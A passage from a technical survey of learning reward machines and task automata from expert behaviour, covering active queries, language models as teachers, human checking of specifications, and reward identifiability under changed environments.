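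The three-node machine is not perfect but still allows optimal behaviour. Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted to search for such machines directly, but that would require working out the best policy for every candidate, which takes too much computation.

They search instead for a machine that narrows down what can come next. For each node and current label, the learner collects the set of labels that have followed in the recordings. It then adds up the logarithms of the set sizes over all recorded steps and looks for the machine with the lowest total. If the machine has only one node, five labels can follow the hallway: the button room, or either of the other rooms with or without a cookie. If the machine has recorded that the cookie is in the green room, only three remain, and that step adds log 3 ≈ 1.10 to the total instead of log 5 ≈ 1.61.

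This search does not use the rewards. Afterwards, the learner labels each arrow with the average reward it observed there. The resulting diagram is called a reward machine, but its nodes depend only on how the environment behaves.

The learned reward machine works well as a memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues' learner collected 200,000 random steps, then improved the machine while the agent learned its policy. In the cookie task, the agent's median performance over 30 runs reached the optimum. Four standard methods, three of them with neural network memories, made little progress even in their best runs.

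The search can still miss an event that the agent needs to remember. In a counterexample by Toro Icarte and colleagues, an invisible force usually pushes the agent down when it tries to move up towards a cookie, and a button switches the force off. The agent should press the button first. But pressing it changes only the agent's chance of reaching the cookie, not which labels can follow, so nothing leads the search to create a node for the button.

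### A goal or a memory

According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, the smallest reward machine that explains the rewards is suitable when the agent sees the whole environment, but of limited use otherwise. In the locked-room task, the two-node machine does not record whether the agent has the key. This harms only an agent that has to rely on the machine to know what it is carrying, because an agent that could see the key in its hand would need no memory beyond the machine.

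The two-node machine states the goal better because it leaves out the key. If someone leaves the door unlocked, the agent can reach the toilet without the key and then sit on the sofa, and the two-node machine gives the reward. A machine with a separate stage for fetching the key has no entry for this case, because nobody in the observed behaviour reached the toilet without the key. If missing entries mean "stay", that machine remains at its first stage and gives no reward, even though the agent has earned it.

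This assumes that the designer cares about the key only as a way through the door. If the agent was also supposed to collect the key for its own sake, perhaps because a guest had lost it, the rewards in the locked building would be the same, because the agent can't reach the toilet without it. Leaving the key out of the description of the goal would then be a mistake that we couldn't detect from any recording made in this building. The carpet around the stairs is ambiguous in the same way. In both tasks, the smaller description is a reasonable guess about the goal, but the rewards do not confirm it.

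The opposite mistake is to take something the machine records for part of the goal. Suppose the cookie building also had a hallway switch that turned a lamp in the blue room on and off. A perfect machine would have to record whether the lamp was on, because that affects what the agent will see when it enters the room. This would double the number of nodes from four to eight, and ten such lamps would multiply the original four by 1,024. Someone who read the diagram as a description of the task might conclude that the designer cared about the lamps.

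An expert in the corridor acts differently with the key than without it. A learner that sees only behaviour, such as Shehab and colleagues', would therefore also separate these two cases if the area were the only part of the state it saw. Its diagram would then combine the goal with the means of reaching it. Wu and colleagues avoid this by keeping two machines. A person who wants to know the goal can read the reward machine alone, and an agent can use both.

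### Can people check a learned automaton?

Abate and colleagues say that their automaton is easy enough to interpret that a person can verify that the learned task contains no misspecifications. They also prove that the true automaton cannot always be identified from the environment and the rewards. This does not rule out their claim, because a designer also knows what they wanted and could remove the carpet from the automaton. But the claim depends on whether people notice such errors, which Abate and colleagues did not test.

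Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested a similar claim about signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must be true and when. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable. None of the papers had tested this on anyone but their own authors.

They then recruited 62 adults, from members of the public to researchers in formal methods, the field that studies such notations. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win, and invalid if some permitted plan could lose or if no plan could satisfy it. Participants chose among these three answers and were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

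Participants preferred an English translation to the formulas, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the formulas, the translation and a decision tree. The 13 people who knew formal methods well tended to score somewhat higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The kind of error people made matters most for learned automata. They usually judged the valid specifications, which were half of the total, correctly, but usually misjudged those that allowed the player to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Someone checking a task automaton this way would trace the route from coffee to stairs, see that it works, and approve the diagram. They might well notice an extra carpet step on that route, but they would be less likely to notice a missing arrow for breaking the decorations,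 because the successful route does not use it.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people look further in a follow-up also titled *STL*. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group only gave answers. The other two also had to support their answers by drawing either three winning routes or one losing route that the specification allowed, and one of these two groups was told whether its routes satisfied the rules.

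| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% |
| Draw routes, no feedback | 66% |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. This was much higher than in the first study, partly because there were only two possible answers. Accuracy was about 18 per cent of the way from guessing to perfect in the first study and 30 per cent in the second.

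Neither study used task automata, and a diagram with five nodes may be easier to check than a formula with dozens of symbols. Those who claim that people can check task automata still need to provide evidence, especially since decision trees, which are also diagrams, did not help.

Judging one run may be easier than judging a whole specification. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers who knew a related logic whether particular runs satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found higher accuracy than in their own study, though Greenman's participants had more training and only two answer options. Those participants still had more trouble with runs that did not satisfy the formula than with runs that did.

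A learner could use this by showing people a run on which two candidates disagree. In the carpet example, the agent would climb the stairs without stepping on the carpet. Nobody can record such a run in the original house, but the designer can say whether it should count. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) uses this approach to choose between two formal versions of a programmer's intention. In one example, the versions differ only when the item a program inserts is empty, so the system asks about that case. The experiments replaced the user with a program that knew the correct answer, so they do not measure how well people would answer.

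In *CEDAR* (2026), the system learned automata for three rules in the game Minecraft, such as mining only at night, and a person corrected it with four to eight counterexamples per rule. A wrong counterexample can lead the system to the wrong automaton. One of the paper's authors supplied all the counterexamples, so the results do not show how much the automata would change if someone with a different understanding of the rules supplied them.

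## A warehouse task in which the learner asks for missing behaviour

If the recordings lack an informative run, a learner can ask for one. The learner in Shehab and colleagues' 2026 paper picks two histories and asks how the expert would act after each. It starts with less information than the one in the patrol because it doesn't know the labels. It sees only which cell the robot is in and what the robot does there.

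The main example is a warehouse on a 4 by 4 grid. A robot repeatedly visits a pickup point at the bottom right and then a drop-off point at the top left. It should avoid a danger zone of four cells in the bottom middle. The learner has to infer both the machine and which cells share a label.

### Learning the labels and the machine together

Without labels, a history is a sequence of cells. The expert's behaviour becomes a history policy,

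π_h(a|s,τ) = π(a|s, δᵤ\*(u₀, L(τ))),

where τ is the sequence of cells so far and L(τ) is the corresponding sequence of labels. A negative example is now a pair of cell sequences after which the robot acts differently in the same cell. Suppose the robot is in the middle of the grid. If it has just come from the bottom right corner, it leans towards the top left, and otherwise it leans towards the bottom right. The two histories must lead to different nodes, so some cell on one of the routes changes the stage. Comparisons with other routes show which cell it is.

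As in the patrol, Shehab and colleagues give the problem to a satisfiability solver. For each label p, a matrix B_p records which node leads to which. New variables L_pk are true if cell k carries label p, and each cell must carry exactly one label. With four labels, the effect of entering cell k is

Mₖ = (B₁ ∧ L₁ₖ) ∨ (B₂ ∧ L₂ₖ) ∨ (B₃ ∧ L₃ₖ) ∨ (B₄ ∧ L₄ₖ).

Only one of the L variables for cell k is true, so Mₖ equals the matrix of that cell's label and replaces that matrix in the patrol's constraints. The solver therefore chooses the labels and the arrows together. With three nodes and four labels, there are about 570 trillion ways to choose both, even after fixing the first cell's label to avoid some duplicates.

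Given the expert's behaviour after all histories of up to nine cells, the solver found 12 solutions, all renamings of the true machine and its labels. Three labels can swap names in six ways, so 12 solutions implies that two nodes can also swap, for a total of three nodes including the initial one. The third node presumably records that the robot has entered the danger zone. If so, the robot has nothing left to gain after that and moves at random, which makes the mistake visible. The task has no successful ending, so the learner can't merge success with failure as it did with the blocks.

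The depth bound is still |S| × u_max², or 144 for this warehouse with a limit of three nodes. The earlier proof removed any part of a run that started and ended at the same cell, true node and learned node. Labels depend only on the cell in both the true and learned machines, so removing that part still doesn't change what comes later. The number of labels doesn't affect the bound, and a learner that doesn't know how many there are can allow one per cell.

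Behaviour shows only how a cell affects the task, so allowing more labels than necessary makes the labelling ambiguous. With a fifth label, the solver could split the ordinary floor between two labels with identical effects in hundreds of ways. For the same reason, if the designer had a separate label for carpet that no arrow used, the learner would group the carpet with the floor.

In 2020, Toro Icarte and colleagues listed learning a reward machine together with its labelling function as an open problem. Shehab and colleagues describe their method as the first to do this using only state-based traces. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, had already trained a neural network to learn both the machine and the labelling function from images or coordinates, but their learner observes the rewards and is given the true number of labels. They also evaluated their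 method by how much reward the agent collected, which doesn't show whether the learned labels were the intended ones.

### Choosing a question

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and Shehab and colleagues found depths beyond 10 practically infeasible to solve in full. Their query method instead starts from a shallow depth at which many candidates remain, and then repeats these steps:

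1. Take a sample of the surviving candidates.
2. For each one, search at random for pairs of histories, one step longer than before, that end in the same cell and that this candidate sends to the same node.
3. For each pair, count how many candidates in the sample send the two histories to the same node and how many send them to different nodes. The smaller of the two counts is the pair's score.
4. Ask how the expert acts after the histories in the 250 pairs with the highest scores.
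5. If the expert acts differently after the two histories in a pair, add the pair as a negative example, and solve again.

The method stops when all remaining candidates are renamings of one machine.

Suppose eight candidates remain. In four, the bottom right corner is the pickup point, and in the other four it is ordinary floor. The learner picks two routes to the same cell in the middle, one of which passes through the corner. The two routes lead to different nodes in the first four candidates and to the same node in the others. If the expert acts differently after the two routes, the four candidates with an ordinary corner are wrong. Two more tests that each split the remaining candidates evenly would leave one, provided the expert again acts differently after the two routes in each test.

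If the expert acts the same way after both routes, all eight candidates remain, because two different nodes can produce the same behaviour. This makes the questions less efficient than ordinary yes-or-no questions, but splitting the candidates evenly is still best. The table assumes that the eight candidates are equally likely and that different nodes always produce different behaviour.

| Candidates that predict different nodes | Chance that the expert acts differently | Candidates removed if it does | Average number removed |
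|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 7 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 2/8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4/8 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 6/8 | 2 | 1.5 |

If both answers removed candidates, an even split would remove four every time.

Shehab and colleagues justify the method by observing that many histories are redundant, but they overstate this when they say that a longer history cannot remove candidates if its extra steps leave the task at the same node. In the errand, walking from the shop to the bench leaves the task at the same node, but an observer cannot see that the agent has a stamp until the agent reaches the bench. The mistake does not affect the method, which ranks pairs only by how the candidates disagree.

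### Results in the warehouse and the patrol

Shehab and colleagues compared their method with one that asks about random pairs. They also repeated the patrol of rooms A, B, C and D with the labels hidden.

| | Warehouse | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Starting depth | 3 | 6 |
| Candidates at that depth | over 150,000 | 1,152 |
| Renamings of the true machine | 12 | 36 |
| Result with the larger sample | all 15 trials succeed by depth 12 (sample of 100) | 96.6% of 30 trials succeed by depth 13 (sample of 200) |
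| Result with the smaller sample | reaches the true machine by depth 18 (sample of 50) | 83.3% of trials succeed by depth 13 (sample of 100) |
| Random questions | no useful constraint by depth 20 | 378 candidates left on average |

In the warehouse task, the learner kept only 10,000 of the initial candidates. This sample almost certainly left out some of the 12 correct solutions, but the learner uses it only to choose questions. The solver can find the missing solutions again when it runs with the new negative examples.

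In the patrol, each machine appears under 36 names, so the 1,152 candidates amount to about 32 different machines. With known labels, the same depth was enough to identify the true one. Random questions left about ten. A random pair of histories helps only if the expert acts differently after the two and some remaining candidate sends both to the same node. Few pairs meet both conditions. The full method also recovered rooms shaped like Tetris pieces, so it doesn't depend on rooms being square.

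The next table compares the cost of using all histories in the patrol with the cost of asking questions.

| | All histories to depth 9 | Questions to depth 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find negative examples | 27 s | 1,128 s |
| Time in the solver | 7,159 s | 2,417 s |
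| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Asking questions takes about half as long as the exhaustive version and needs less than a hundredth of the memory. The solver spent 2,350 of its 2,417 seconds on the starting point, depth 6, and the later questions covered at most 1,750 pairs. The memory comparison somewhat overstates the query method's advantage, because Shehab and colleagues gave the solver only 5,000 negative examples for each final cell in the exhaustive version. These made up at most 80,000 of the 414 million and were enough to find the right answer.

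### What a question requires of the expert

The learner in these experiments could look up the expert's exact action probabilities after any history. This is easy when the expert is a program, but when it is a person or an animal, someone has to lead it through the history and then watch what it does.

Waiting for the history to occur naturally would take far too long. If the expert moves almost at random among four actions, as the earlier patroller did, a particular route of 13 cells occurs about once in 17 million runs from the same start. Estimating probabilities also requires repeated observations. By the test that Shehab and colleagues used for the mice, the learner would need 328 observations of each history to detect a difference of 0.5 between two sets of action probabilities. The 3,500 histories in 1,750 pairs would therefore require about 1.1 million staged runs.

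Staging a situation can reveal behaviour that recording would miss. A strict expert never enters the danger zone by choice, but it must act if someone puts it there. However, the expert may have no settled way of acting in a situation it never meets. A trained controller might behave erratically there, and the learner would mistake this for a change of stage. This method treats each negative example as a hard constraint, so a single false one can rule out the true machine.

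### What no question about behaviour can settle

A silent transition leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged after every history, so the learner cannot detect it by asking about more histories. Suppose the warehouse's designer distinguished between entering the danger zone with and without a load, but the robot gave up in both cases. The learner would get the same answers whether the true machine had one failure node or two.

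Questions about behaviour also cannot cover histories that the environment rules out, such as entering the locked room E. Both gaps affect when the learner stops, because it looks for a single machine up to renaming. In the block task with four nodes, more than 1,000 solutions would remain however many questions it asked. Shehab and colleagues suggest stopping instead when all the candidates are policy-equivalent. This would need an equivalence test, which they have not yet built into the method.

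### Asking about the task instead

A learner can avoid both problems by asking someone who knows the task whether a given run would complete it. Nobody has to perform the run, so the learner can ask about a locked room. The answers can also distinguish success from failure, because the designer of the block task would accept the run X, Y and reject the run X, D, even though the robot acts the same way after both.

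Angluin calls this a membership query in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). Her algorithm L\*, published a year earlier, records the answers to such queries in a table and uses the table to build an automaton. A table with two columns is enough for the errand.

| Events so far | Complete if nothing follows? | Complete if P follows? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| S | no | yes |
| S, P | yes | yes |

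The three rows differ, so there are at least three nodes. To find where an arrow leads, the learner adds one event and looks for a matching row. The answers after S, B are "no" and "yes", the same as after S, so L\* draws the bench arrow from that node back to itself. The learner needs 17 questions to fill in all nine arrows.

Rows that match might still differ on a longer continuation. L\* therefore also uses equivalence queries. It presents its whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a run that the automaton classifies wrongly. If the teacher answers both kinds of query correctly, L\* finds the smallest correct automaton after a number of queries that grows only polynomially.

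A person can rarely answer an equivalence query reliably, because it requires judging a whole specification, which the participants in Siu and colleagues' study often got wrong. The usual substitutes are to test random runs, or to find two small automata that fit the answers so far and ask about a run on which they differ.

Membership queries can also be hard to answer, because a learner that composes its own examples often produces strange ones that people cannot classify reliably, such as a blur halfway between a handwritten 5 and a 7. If the teacher may decline to answer, the efficiency guarantee may no longer hold. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) studies a related setting in which some answers carry no information, and gives no polynomial bound on the number of queries. Whether any learner could achieve such a bound with that kind of teacher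 is an open problem.

Wrong answers do the most harm when they follow a pattern. Khmelnitsky (2022) found in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* that a version of L\* works well despite random errors but poorly with structured ones. A teacher who has misunderstood a rule makes structured errors, because they misjudge every run that involves the rule in the same way.

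### A language model as the teacher

In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) used a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, to answer the membership queries. They reused the grid with water and lava, where a wet robot has to dry off before recharging. They gave the model an English description of the rules, then asked it questions such as whether the sequence yellow, blue was acceptable. The model could write out its reasoning but had to finish with "yes", "no" or, in some versions, "unsure".

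The learner combined these answers with the earlier search through two demonstrations. Each round, the search proposed some successful and failed runs, and the model then answered up to 32 questions about others. Without questions, the search did not find an automaton that scored as well as the true one within the allowed rounds. Scores generally improved with more questions. Many searches produced exactly the right automaton, and others produced one nearly indistinguishable from it in this grid.

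The demonstrations still mattered. Even when the description contained all the rules, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds to find a good automaton. When the description left out the rule about drying, the demonstrations made up for the omission if the learner asked only about runs on which two candidate automata disagreed. L\* did worse, especially without the full rules, because it asks many questions whose answers hardly matter, and each extra question makes it more likely that the model will invent an answer.

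Allowing the model to answer "unsure" also improved the results. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had noticed that the model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but then gave a definite answer. The learner based on disagreements can ignore an "unsure" and ask something else. L\* needs an entry for every cell of its table, so for L\* they counted "unsure" as "no". But according to *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), models that may abstain still give confident false answers and also decline questions they should answer.

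Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues do not report how often the model's answers were wrong. In a printed sample of its reasoning, the model accepted the sequence yellow, blue because it contains a recharge tile, without mentioning the rule about water. This gives some cause for concern, because checking one rule and stopping is a structured error of the kind that L\* handles badly.

Giving a language model the learner's role is harder. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer regular expressions, which can describe the same sets of sequences as automata. A program with access to the right answer responded to each attempt with counterexamples. On the hardest problems in two collections, the counterexamples raised the success rate from 3.2 to 38.1 per cent and from 38.9 to 74.1 per cent. A constraint solver cannot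 propose an expression that contradicts the examples it has been given, but the models sometimes did, so Liu and colleagues added a step that checks each proposal and asks for repairs.

### Machines written from a description

A language model can also skip the questions and write the whole machine. In 2024, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found that asking for an automaton directly gave seemingly random results. Newer models do much better. In *ARM-FM* (2025), by Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, a model writes the reward machine and the code that assigns the labels, a second model criticizes them, and a person can check the result. On 1,000 generated tasks, larger models produced correct machines and code more reliably. Another language model judged correctness, however, and it could have missed the same errors as the models it judged.

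In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) compared machines written by a model with machines written by experts. Google's Gemma-4-31B attempted 12 tasks ten times each, and in 114 of the 120 attempts its machine agreed with the expert's on every sequence of labels. The other six machines were malformed, which is easier to notice than a wrong arrow. When the model received the list of labels, all 120 machines were correct.

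Labels inferred from images caused more trouble. Parac and Ardon used the same model to detect, for example, whether a drawer was open. In 11 of 12 tasks, robots trained with these labels did about as well as robots trained with the true ones. In the remaining task, which required closing a drawer and a window and locking both, the success rate was 0.53, compared with 0.97 for the true labels. The model was least reliable at detecting that the drawer and window were closed.

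To limit such damage, Parac and Ardon's method keeps a probability for each node instead of choosing a single node. Without these probabilities, the success rate in the same task was 0.16. In a simpler grid task with 2 per cent of the labels flipped at random, the success rate was 0.79 with them and 0.55 without. The method requires an estimate of how often each label is wrong, which Parac and Ardon obtained from recordings with correct labels.

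The descriptions in this test stated every rule, including what to avoid. If someone described the warehouse job as "take items from the pickup point to the drop-off point", a model could write a machine that fits the description but has no arrow for the danger zone. It might add one if the zone were an obvious hazard, such as lava, but it would have no reason to add one for four unmarked cells unless it also had data showing the expert detouring around them.

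## Using the learned reward in a different environment

People usually need a learned reward to work beyond the environment where they recorded the expert. For example, a robot may move to another building, someone may open a door, or the floor may get wet. A reward that fits even unlimited recordings from the old conditions can then lead to the wrong behaviour.

### Two grids with the same reward

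*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two small gridworlds that share one reward. Each cell is white or grey, the reward depends only on the colour, and one cell ends the run. The grids differ only in layout. For each grid, Larian and colleagues work out the set of all rewards under which the expert's routes are optimal. The set for the first grid lies inside the set for the second. A reward learned in the first grid therefore also fits the second, but one learned in the second may fail in the first.

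In a simplified version, suppose each white cell carries a penalty of 1 and each grey cell a penalty of 4, and the robot can either cross one grey cell or take a detour over white ones. The detour has three white cells in the first grid and two in the second. An expert takes the detour in both. An observer who knows the penalty for a white cell can infer that the penalty for a grey cell is more than 3 in the first grid, but only that it is more than 2 in the second. An observer of the second grid might therefore settle on 2.5. A robot using that value in the first grid would cross the grey cell and incur a penalty of 4 instead of 3. A value learned in the first grid would still lead the robot to take the detour in the second, because any value above 3 is also above 2.

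Larian and colleagues also sampled 200 layouts of six cells each. Some layouts narrowed the possible rewards to a thin wedge, while others, usually those with more grey cells, left a much larger set.

Their theorem shows that more feedback from one environment may not help. Any two runs can differ in how much of each feature (here, each colour) they contain. If a second environment makes possible a difference that is not a weighted sum of the differences in the first, then some wrong reward agrees with all the feedback the first environment could ever provide but contradicts feedback from the second. For example, a cost of 10 for a grey cell fits all possible feedback from the first grid. In a third grid, however, the expert crosses the grey cell rather than take a detour of five white cells, which contradicts that cost.

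The proof starts with the true reward and adds a change that doesn't affect any comparison in the first environment. It then enlarges that change enough to reverse a comparison in the second. This guarantees only that the resulting reward ranks some pair of runs in the wrong order. If both runs are poor, a robot that plans with this reward may still find the best route.

### Changes that behaviour does not reveal

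*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives general results on which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged. Two kinds of change matter most, and a three-state example can show both.

A robot handles one parcel at a time, which is at the depot, on the shelf or on the floor. At the depot, the robot can wait or carry the parcel. If the robot carries it, the parcel reaches the shelf 80 per cent of the time and otherwise falls on the floor. On the next step a new parcel appears at the depot, whatever the robot does. The true reward is 10 for the shelf, −20 for the floor and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. Carrying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, so it is better than waiting.

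Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. For example, rewards of 0 for the shelf and 20 for the floor also average 4, since the floor has probability 0.2 and 0.2 × 20 = 4.

Potential shaping, which appeared in the patrol example, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Suppose Φ is −20 for the shelf and 0 elsewhere. The reward for reaching the shelf is then 10 − 18 = −8, and the reward for the next step is 20. Discounting reduces the 20 to 18, so the total for a delivery is still 10.

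| Event | True reward | After redistribution | After shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel reaches the shelf | 10 | 0 | −8 |
| Parcel falls on the floor | −20 | 20 | −20 |
| New parcel after a delivery | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| New parcel after a fall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot with any of these rewards behaves in the same way, although one of them pays it only for dropping parcels.

The next table gives some of Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data.

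| What the learner observes | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| A soft expert's policy in every state | Shaping and redistribution |
| A soft expert's runs | The same, plus any change to steps that no run can reach |
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A strict expert's runs | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states it visits |
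| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, plus any change to steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Only changes to impossible steps |

The last row gives the strongest result because a part of a run can be a single step, so a rater could compare a delivery directly with a fall. The robot's choices never provide that comparison. The rater's errors also help, because their frequency shows how large each difference is, while a rater who never erred would reveal only the order. But this result holds only if the rater's errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

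Apart from redistribution, a soft expert's runs are subject to the limit that *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves, which also applied to the patrol. The transitions that no run can reach, discussed in earlier sections, could have any reward.

### When the conditions change

While conditions stay the same, none of these changes affects the robot's behaviour. If the floor is wet and half of all parcels fall, carrying is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 under the true reward, so the robot should wait. Under the redistributed reward, carrying is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the robot would keep carrying parcels and dropping half of them.

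The shaped reward still works on the wet floor, because a delivery is still worth 10. It fails if the discount factor changes. With γ = 0.5, the shaped reward makes a delivery worth −8 + 0.5 × 20 = 2, and carrying is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2.4. The robot would wait, although carrying is worth 4 under the true reward.

| Undetected change | New transition probabilities | New discount factor |
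|---|---|---|
| Shaping | harmless | can mislead |
| Redistribution | can mislead | harmless |
| Rewards for events that were impossible | can mislead if the events become possible | harmless |

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that even a small change in the environment can cause a large error if the learner cannot detect redistribution. If the transition probabilities differ at all, even in one state, two rewards that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart as possible in the new environment. The same is true of learners that cannot detect shaping if the discount factor changes at all, provided the robot's actions have some effect.

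In the parcel example, payments of 100 for the shelf and −380 for the floor also average 4 at a success rate of 80 per cent. If the rate falls to 79 per cent, carrying becomes worth 79 − 79.8 = −0.8 under these payments, so the robot stops carrying parcels. Under the true reward, carrying is still worth 3.7. Skalse and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for any set of average payments in the new environment, some reward fits the old behaviour and produces exactly those averages wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

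These are worst cases. Few designers would set a penalty of 380 for a dropped parcel, and a learner biased toward small or simple rewards would not choose such numbers. If true rewards also tend to be simple, that learner may do much better than the theorems suggest. But its success then depends on that bias, which did not come from the recordings.

Restricting rewards to depend only on the state and the action does not solve the problem either. In Kang's formula for this case, shaping uses the average potential over the results of an action, which depends on the old success rate. Suppose the true reward pays 4 for carrying a parcel, wherever the parcel ends up. With a potential of 30 for the shelf, the shaped reward is 4 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 30 = 25.6 for carrying and −30 for the step after a delivery. If the robot improves and never drops a parcel, carrying is worth 25.6 − 0.9 × 30 = −1.4, so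 the robot stops carrying parcels.

Economists commonly remove the freedom to shape by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, for example that it is 0. A model of a bus company's decisions might take the cost of a new engine as given. Kang proves that the expert's policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor then completely determine a reward of this restricted form. If the assumed value is wrong, the learned reward still predicts behaviour in the old conditions, so the error cannot be detected from the old recordings, but predictions for new conditions may be wrong.

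Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2017, tries to separate the reward from the potential during training. According to Kang, it recovers a transferable reward only if four conditions hold together:

- The reward depends on the state alone.
- Every action has a fixed result.
- The transitions connect the states well enough, and the data cover them.
- Training reaches its exact solution.

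A parcel that sometimes falls already violates the second.

### A new door in the patrol building

When an event in a reward machine is never reached, both its reward and the stage it leads to can be unknown. An example is the earlier patrol of rooms A, B, C and D, with room E locked. We treat each room as a single place to keep the arithmetic short. In the true machine, entering E never changes the stage. In an alternative machine, entering E when B is next moves the task to the stage where D is next, and entering E at any other stage has no effect. Both machines give a reward of 1 for completing a round and no other reward. They are policy-equivalent as long as E is locked.

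Then someone opens doors from E to rooms A and D. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot has just entered A, so it needs B next.

| Circuit | Value under the true machine | Value under the rival |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9²/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.36 | 2.36 |
| A, E, D | 0 | 0.9/(1 − 0.9³) = 3.32 |

A robot that plans with the rival machine repeats the short circuit forever. It never visits B or C again and earns no reward under the true machine, even though the rival machine fitted the old patrol perfectly.

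The diagram does not mark the arrows for E as guesses, so nobody who opens the door has a reason to check them. Removing the carpet from Abate and colleagues' automaton was a similar guess about houses that nobody had recorded.

### Recordings from several environments

One remedy is to watch the expert in more than one environment. Suppose we know that waiting and receiving a new parcel pay nothing, and let x be the payment for the shelf and y the payment for the floor. On the dry floor, a soft expert's choices reveal the average value of carrying, so

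0.8x + 0.2y = 4.

On the wet floor, where half of the parcels fall, they reveal that

0.5x + 0.5y = −5.

Only x = 10 and y = −20 satisfy both equations, so two floors settle what unlimited recordings on one could not.

A strict expert would show only that it carries on the dry floor and waits on the wet one. The penalty for a fall must then be between one and four times the payment for a delivery. Watching the expert choose on more floors could narrow this range but would never give an exact figure.

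*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits Cao and colleagues' 2021 paper with showing that observing a soft expert in several environments can reduce the ambiguity about its reward. Larian and colleagues study how to choose the environments. In their method, a teacher who knows the true reward first picks the grid environments whose feedback rules out the most wrong rewards, then picks the most useful feedback within them. They compared this with the same amount of feedback drawn at random from all the grids.

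The experiments used two kinds of grid world, one plain and one with lava, with 50 grids of each kind. Ten of each 50 were kept for testing, and the whole procedure was repeated ten times. Robots taught by the selective method lost no reward on the plain test grids and almost none on the lava ones, whichever kind of feedback they received. Random teaching led to losses in every case.

The next table shows the average number of grids each method used. A correction is an improved version of the robot's run, and an emergency stop shows only that the rest of a run was not worth continuing.

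| Feedback | Plain world: selected | Plain world: random | Lava world: selected | Lava world: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Random teaching used slightly more grids and still did worse, so the choice of grids and feedback must matter more than the number of grids. Demonstrations needed the fewest grids because each one rules out many alternatives. Emergency stops were the weakest kind of feedback. In a set of lava grids that Larian and colleagues show in detail, emergency stops left an average loss of 0.188, while the other three kinds of feedback left no loss.

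However, the teacher had to know the reward in advance. The experiment shows how few grids can be enough, but not how to find them without already knowing the reward. The test grids also came from the same generator as the training grids, so they contained no new kinds of event.

For the patrol, recordings from ten more buildings would not help if E were locked in all of them. Recordings from one building with E open would be enough, provided that the expert sometimes enters E. The harder part of this remedy is therefore anticipating which conditions will change, rather than collecting enough recordings.

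### Choosing for the worst remaining candidate

If no further recordings are available, the learner can keep every reward that fits the existing ones instead of picking one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the plan or estimate whose largest loss across these rewards is smallest. In planning, the loss is regret, the difference in value between the best plan and the chosen one. In comparing two policies, it is the error in the estimated difference between their values.

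To handle comparisons, the Rob-ReL algorithm finds the largest and smallest differences, M and m, that any candidate allows. It estimates the difference as the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2.

In one example, Alice likes or dislikes various objects along a three-lane road. The learner has to estimate how much more she would like always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The learner gets one demonstration and five comparisons, which leave candidate values for the difference ranging from −0.62 to 1.02. It estimates 0.2 and reports that the error is at most 0.82. A learner that picked one candidate arbitrarily could be wrong by up to 1.64 and could not detect the error.

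The reported error range may be more useful than the estimate. The range includes both negative and positive values, so the six pieces of feedback do not even show which way of driving Alice prefers, though someone who saw only the estimate of 0.2 would think they did.

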